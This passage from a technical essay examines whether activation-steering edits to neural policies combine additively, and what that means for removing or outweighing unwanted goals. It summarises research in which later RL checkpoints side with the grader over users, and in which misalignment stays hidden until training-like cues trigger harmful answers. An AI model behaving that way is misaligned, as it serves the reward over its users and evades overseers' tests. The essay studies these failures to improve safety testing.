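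|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.88 | −0.09 |

The effects of the two edits on the logits add exactly at every dose. In probabilities, their combined effect can appear larger than, equal to or smaller than the sum of their separate effects, depending on where the researcher measures it.

A full sweep of doses avoids this problem, even if the saturation happens deep inside the network. The whole curve moves sideways if the second edit adds to the first before the saturating step, and stretches vertically if the second edit acts as a gate that turns the first one's effect up or down. Pinto compared these two descriptions for the change from chat to agent and found that sideways movement fitted better in all five cases. A pure shift typically accounted for about 95 per cent of the improvement in fit, though in three cases the shift near the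 top of the curve differed from the shift near the bottom. This suggests that context acts on this trait roughly like an extra dose. Nobody seems to have run such a sweep for two vectors, and the cheese and top-right vectors would suit one well.

Pinto's data also include a case where damage to the model's output could be mistaken for an effect. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent almost always showed the trait at a dose of 30 but never at 43, because the text had become incoherent. A curve fitted through both points put the half-way dose 20 units higher in the agent than in the chat, while reading it directly off the data put it 3.6 units lower. Pinto excluded this case under an automatic rule set in advance.

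### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested how a language model weighs conflicting motives, a question that work on style vectors leaves open. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then checked whose preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more.

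Reinforcement learning therefore shifted the balance between the two motives. But the method doesn't involve looking inside the model, and a changing balance is compatible with every design in the table of mice. Suppose a model sided with the grader 50 per cent of the time before training and 73 per cent afterwards. The grader's pull may have grown by 1 on the logit scale, or the users' pull may have shrunk by 1. Or the model may follow one side completely in each situation, and now follow the grader in more of them.

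Instilled beliefs could still serve as the edits in a two-by-two test. One copy of the model would learn only what the grader wants, another only what the users want, a third both, and a fourth neither.

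## What failed addition means for editing goals

An engineer who finds an unwanted goal in a policy could try to remove it, outweigh it with a better goal, or replace its target. Each approach suits a different kind of network, and a network design that helps one approach can prevent another from working.

### Removing, outweighing and replacing

*Removing* a goal means making the policy indifferent to an outcome, as when subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. This works only if the engineer can find every pathway through which the goal acts, including any backups, and no other goal uses those pathways. Even after a perfect removal, the policy still follows its remaining goals, so the mouse goes to the corner of the maze.

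*Outweighing* leaves the unwanted goal in place and strengthens another until that one decides the action. Of the editing aims, it depends most on effects adding. Suppose L, the logit of the cheese step minus the logit of the corner step, follows a bell curve across mazes, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. If effects add, the mouse still prefers the cheese in 4 per cent of mazes after an edit that lowers L by 5 in every maze, and in about 1 in 1,700 after one that lowers L by 8. If the response saturates and L never falls by more than 3, the mouse still prefers the cheese in 23 per cent of mazes, however strong the edit. Outweighing also fails under gating, because strengthening an idle goal has no effect.

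*Replacing the target* changes which goal the network pursues but keeps the parts that pursue it. It suits the network that Wentworth imagined, where edits to a single stored target overwrite each other. A large interaction therefore counts against outweighing, but we would expect one if replacement is going to work. Replacement fails if the policy relies on shortcuts that suit only the old goal, or if the target has to change in several places at once. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a 2025 paper on AND, OR and ADDER gates, describes a related problem in which a search that restores the parts of an AND circuit one at a time can discard a part the circuit needs.

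In the maze, replacement worked only in part. Mini and colleagues overwrote the cheese channels with activations from mazes where the cheese was in the bottom right. This changed the target of the cheese goal, but the mouse usually followed its other goal and went to the top right.

### The price of testing combinations

Turner considered the many possible combinations of vectors a benefit. If vectors combine cleanly and each is either on or off, ten of them give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the policy, but someone also has to know how each version behaves.

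If the effects of ten edits add, an engineer can predict the effects of all 1,024 combinations by testing each edit alone and running the policy once with no edits. If pairs of edits can interact, the engineer also needs to test each of the 45 pairs. If larger groups can interact as well, any of the remaining 968 combinations could have an effect that these tests don't predict.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for activation patching. The effect of patching several components together is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more of them. The paper concludes that the only methods guaranteed to account for all these terms require a search too large for current models.

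Small interactions can also accumulate. Suppose ten edits each raise L by 0.3 when made alone, and every pair has an interaction of −0.1.

| Edits on | Sum of separate effects | Pairs | Total interaction | Actual change in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 21 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 45 | −4.5 | −1.5 |

If L starts at 0, addition predicts that the mouse will take the cheese step 95 per cent of the time with all ten edits on. The actual figure is 18 per cent, even though every edit helps alone and every pair looks nearly additive.

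An interaction of 0.1 is also hard to detect from behaviour. When both steps are about equally likely, the engineer would need roughly 6,400 episodes in each cell of the two-by-two test for the interaction to be two standard errors from zero. Reading the logits directly avoids this problem.

The total is this large because all 45 interactions have the same sign. If their signs were random, they would typically sum to about 0.7 in either direction. A shared sign is plausible when many edits push the same unit towards its limit.

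Weaker edits reduce the problem. If halving the strength of every edit halves its individual effect and quarters each interaction, ten half-strength edits raise L by about 0.4, while ten full-strength edits lower it by 1.5. But the best strength in this example, one third of full strength, raises L by only 0.5.

The engineer also cannot infer the interactions from more detailed tests of single edits. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers an idealised network with linear connections and an output that is a cubic formula in the patched activations. With two components, the formula has 10 coefficients, but patching one component at a time places only 7 independent constraints on them. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints. When such a formula was fitted to single patches in a real language model, its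 predictions of the interaction had a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

### When an edit works in only one direction

The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector works only when added. Both effective edits make the mouse less likely to reach the cheese, which is the goal its designers intended. The reverse edits, which should correct the misgeneralisation, do almost nothing. These results show that an engineer can steer the mouse's goal, but they don't demonstrate a way to correct it.

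Edits that work in only one direction also reduce the number of possible policies. With the five settings that Turner imagined for each vector, ten vectors would give 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) combinations. If each vector has only three distinct settings, the total falls to 3¹⁰ (59,049), or 0.6 per cent as many.

### When the goal survives elsewhere

An engineer who removes the main pathway for a goal may leave weaker ones behind, as Mini and colleagues probably did with the cheese-tracking channels they hadn't found. If the cheese pulls with a strength of 4 and an edit removes 3, leaving 1, the edit will seem to have worked in mazes where the corner pulls with a strength of 2, but the mouse will still go for the cheese where the corner's pull is only 0.5.

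*Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures how much of an effect can remain after an edit to language models that judge whether statements are true. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict, so nearly half remained after the researchers reversed those neurons' signal.

Before any edit, some of the other components contributed against the verdict. Weakening the main signal shrank these contributions, and a strong enough edit reversed them so that they favored the verdict. In one model, a single component's contribution went from −5.7 to +8.7 logits. In models with two main neurons, weakly editing both at once changed these components' contributions by more than the sum of the changes from editing each neuron separately. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore have underestimated the response to removing both.

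A component's effect can even change sign when other components are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 26 of them form the known circuit for supplying the right name. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference in favour of the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated. An engineer who tested those 118 heads only in the intact model would expect them to help in both cases.

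### When weakening one goal selects another

If a network stores its current target as a level on one scale, as the Heist agent might, an engineer can't weaken one target without moving the network towards another. The engineer has to check which targets are next to the unwanted one on that scale, because they might be worse.

Goals can also share a code only partly. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several traits of a language model at once, measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. If all the vectors are scaled to length 1, subtracting the concise vector moves the activations 0.45 units in the expert direction, while subtracting the casual vector moves them 0.46 units away from the empathetic direction. An engineer who knows the cosine can adjust for this overlap at the edited layer, which isn't possible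 when the goals share a single level.

### When the goal stays silent during testing

A gated goal is more dangerous for an editor because the edit can appear to have worked perfectly. The clearest evidence comes from language models. Training one on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three remedies:

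- mixing harmless examples into the training data
- training on harmless examples afterwards
- *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, then leaves it out when people use the model

The researchers asked the models ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly, and then added cues that resembled the training data. For the insecure-code dataset, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The inoculation example involves a different dataset, which was used to train a model to answer as Hitler.

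| Remedy | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% harmless data mixed with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Inoculation against the Hitler persona | At most 1% in 7 of 10 models | Nearly 100% |

The remedies reduced bad behaviour overall, and training on harmless examples afterwards left very little of it even when the cue was present. But the mixed-data model would have looked almost as safe in ordinary tests.

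A rough two-by-two comparison shows that the effects of a coding cue and of harmless training data are far from additive. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results in which GPT-4o, trained only on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on ordinary prompts and 65 per cent on prompts that evoked coding. Mixing in harmless data lowered the log-odds of a misaligned answer on ordinary prompts by at least 4.1. If the same reduction applied with the coding cue, at most 3 per cent of answers would be misaligned, but 22.3 per cent were. The two experiments may have used somewhat different cues, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

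Testers may not guess which prompts will trigger a behaviour. Some inoculated models took on the Hitler persona when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", even though training had used the opposite instruction. Another prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", had no effect on some copies of the model but produced the persona up to 90 per cent of the time in others.

Testing more prompts at random is an inefficient substitute for knowing the cue. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, and the model gives a bad answer to 22.3 per cent of those prompts. Testers would need about 13,400 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

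These models learned by imitating examples, and their harmful answers aren't necessarily goals in the behavioural sense. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had generated itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. The inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found the same pattern after actual reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the model worked as an agent.

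### A protocol for testing an edit

These failures call for different checks, and a reasonable protocol would include six:

1. Build a true counterfactual. To test whether an edit removes the cheese goal, delete the cheese from the image and run the unedited network. The edited policy should match the result at every square, as it did in only some mazes with the cheese vector. This is harder for goals with no visible object, since nobody can delete the corner of a maze.
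2. Test a range of strengths, measured against natural differences. Setting an activation to zero can be a much larger edit than it looks. If a neuron's value is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, setting it to 5 removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 pushes it five times as far below that midpoint as a false statement would.
3. Test both signs, adding each vector as well as subtracting it.
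4. Run all four cells of the two-by-two design, and calculate the interaction separately in each situation. If the edits replace the outputs of components at different depths, changing the earlier one also changes the later one. Kadu and colleagues therefore hold the later component at its original output in one run and replace it in another.
5. Check competence in every cell. The edited mouse should still navigate mazes where its goals agree. Passing this check doesn't show that the unwanted goal has gone: a model that Dubiński and colleagues had trained partly on poisonous fish recipes was as accurate as the original on a standard test of truthfulness, but gave harmful answers to some questions about the sea.
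6. Try new contexts, especially ones that resemble the training in which the unwanted goal developed, and ones where two goals are nearly balanced.

If ten edits have five settings each, including "off", testing every edit and every pair takes 761 runs per situation: one with no edits, 40 with one edit and 720 with two. Covering 100 decision squares would take 76,100 runs, which is easy for a small maze network. An agent whose tasks last for hours would need far more compute, so an engineer might test only the pairs that are likely to operate together.

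### Where rough addition is enough

Engineers may not need exact addition, only a good approximation over the range they use. Kadu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. In the same name-supplying circuit, they changed an earlier head and measured how much this changed the effect of a later head. In the median run, the change was 2.62 per cent of the later head's typical effect. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the interactions stayed within both limits they had set beforehand.

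Other results support this. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, straight lines fitted to three strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9 per cent of the response's range, although the response saturated outside the natural range. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that simply adding vectors works reliably when the layer and strength are right, and attributes earlier failures to poor choices of these.

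These results justify using addition as a first guess for one or two moderate edits, but not for many. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the same circuit in the same model and found an interaction of −2.52 logits between the circuit's 26 heads and the other 118. That is larger than the 1.44 logits the 118 heads contributed in the intact model. There are 3,068 ways to pair a head from one group with a head from the other, so an average interaction of −0.0008 logits per pair would be enough to produce the total. Kadu and colleagues measured a median interaction size of 0.007. The studies used different kinds of patching, and larger groups of heads may also interact, but pairs of heads can clearly be nearly additive even when the whole network interacts strongly.

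Averages can also hide the interactions that matter. In the median run, the largest interaction Kadu and colleagues found was 17.4 per cent of the later head's typical effect, well above the average of 2.62 per cent. To be useful for editing, additivity has to hold for edits strong enough to change the policy's decision, and saturation and gating are most likely to appear at that strength.

Whether an additive approximation is good enough depends on how much error the edits leave room for. Suppose two edits should bring L to −5, and the interaction never exceeds 1 in any tested situation. At worst, L is then −4, and the mouse takes the cheese step less than 2 per cent of the time. If the edits should bring L only to −1.5, the same error could make the mouse take that step 38 per cent of the time. The calculation covers only errors that the tests could reveal, so it can't rule out a goal whose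 cue never appeared in them. That may be acceptable to an engineer adjusting a model's writing style, who can undo the edit if users complain, but not to one who has to establish that a dangerous goal is gone.
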